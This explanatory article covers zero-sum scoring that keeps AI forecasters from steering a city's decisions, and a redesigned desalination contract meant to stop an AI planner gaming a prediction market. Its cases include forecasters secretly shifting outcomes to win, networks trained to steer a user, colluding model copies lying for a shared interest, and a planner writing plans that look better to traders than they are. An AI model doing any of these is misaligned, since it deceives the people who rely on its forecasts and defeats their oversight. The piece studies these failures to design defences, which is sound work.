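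Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and rewards each for beating the average score of the others. When two forecasters are equally accurate, both earn zero under either plan, so neither gains by steering the city towards the more predictable plan. For each plan, the city uses the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster gives plan A 20% and the other gives it 50%, the city still builds plan A, and the first forecaster's expected score is 0.09 lower than the second's.

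Hudson proved that in every equilibrium under these rules, the city chooses the best plan and receives honest forecasts for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can guarantee this result. Forecasts for the rejected plans may be wrong, but the city can get honest forecasts for other acceptable plans by sometimes choosing among them at random.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and can affect the outcome only through the city's choice. Without those assumptions, competition can create a new incentive to interfere. A forecaster that secretly raises plan A's chance from 50% to 90%, and forecasts 90%, beats a rival that still forecasts 50% by 0.16 on average. Lowering the chance to 10%, and forecasting 10%, gives the same advantage, because the city still relies on the rival's 50% forecast and builds plan A.

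Hudson tested the method with small neural networks that predicted which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions. A simulated user chose an action based on the predictions, and the training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing that choice. Networks trained in the usual way became more accurate about the chosen action but much less accurate overall, and the user's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, overall accuracy and the user's results kept improving.

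In a second test, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer the user. Making two slightly different forecasts from the same network compete reduced this behaviour more than removing the reward for it did. The experiment used invented data, so it is still unknown whether the method works for language models forecasting real projects.

### If the competitors cooperate

Cooperation between some forecasters can be useful. When the city averages predictions from three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may be unable to get a good plan chosen if the others have given it low predictions. Hudson points out that several working together could get it chosen and profit.

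If all the forecasters cooperate, the scoring no longer deters lies. Their rewards always add up to zero, so two forecasters that both falsely give plan A a 20% chance lose nothing when the city builds plan B. Any shared interest in plan B, such as a trading position, would then give them enough reason to lie.

A forecaster that maximized only its own reward would break such an agreement, because it could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about plan A. Two copies of one model may be less likely to break it, since whatever leads one to lie will probably lead the other to lie too. In Hudson's experiment, each training update treated the rival's forecast as fixed, which rewards a copy for breaking the agreement. If a developer instead rewarded both copies for their combined score, they would have no incentive to be honest.

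*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, analyses another option, in which one expert recommends a plan and predicts its result. Hudson notes that rewarding the expert in proportion to the benefit would lead to the best choice, but the city would have to put a value on every possible outcome.

### The desalination contract, redesigned

The original contract paid $1 if a clerk entered the plant in the water register by 30 June. Suppose the city replaces it with one that pays a thirtieth of a dollar for each day from 1 to 30 July that the plant supplies enough safe water. Three independent meters measure the flow, and the contract uses the median reading, so one tampered meter can't change the result. Two laboratories test the water. Falsifying one day's result changes the payment by only about 3 cents.

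The developer bars the planner and its other AI agents from trading the contract, and a separate program hedges the electricity costs under fixed rules. An independent engineer sends the results of every pump test directly to traders, so the planner can't hide or delay bad ones.

The city funds an automated market with $b$ at 10,000. If the price starts at 60 cents, the city could lose up to $9,163. A contractor who spent $1,000 to help the planner could still raise the price to 63.8 cents. The developer therefore averages the price over a week of working hours and lets the planner submit only one plan a week. The developer also uses this design for other projects and checks a random sample of their prices against the measured results.

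With these safeguards, the planner gets only one reward a week instead of one an hour, and subsidies for a thousand such contracts could cost up to $9.2 million.

The remaining weakness is that the planner writes the document traders judge. The engineer can publish the pump tests but can't list every problem the planner foresaw and left out. Training will therefore favour plans that look better to traders than they are. If a plan looks 5 points better than it is, the planner gains 5 points without placing a bet or making a false statement. The developer may not find out until the meters start running in July.
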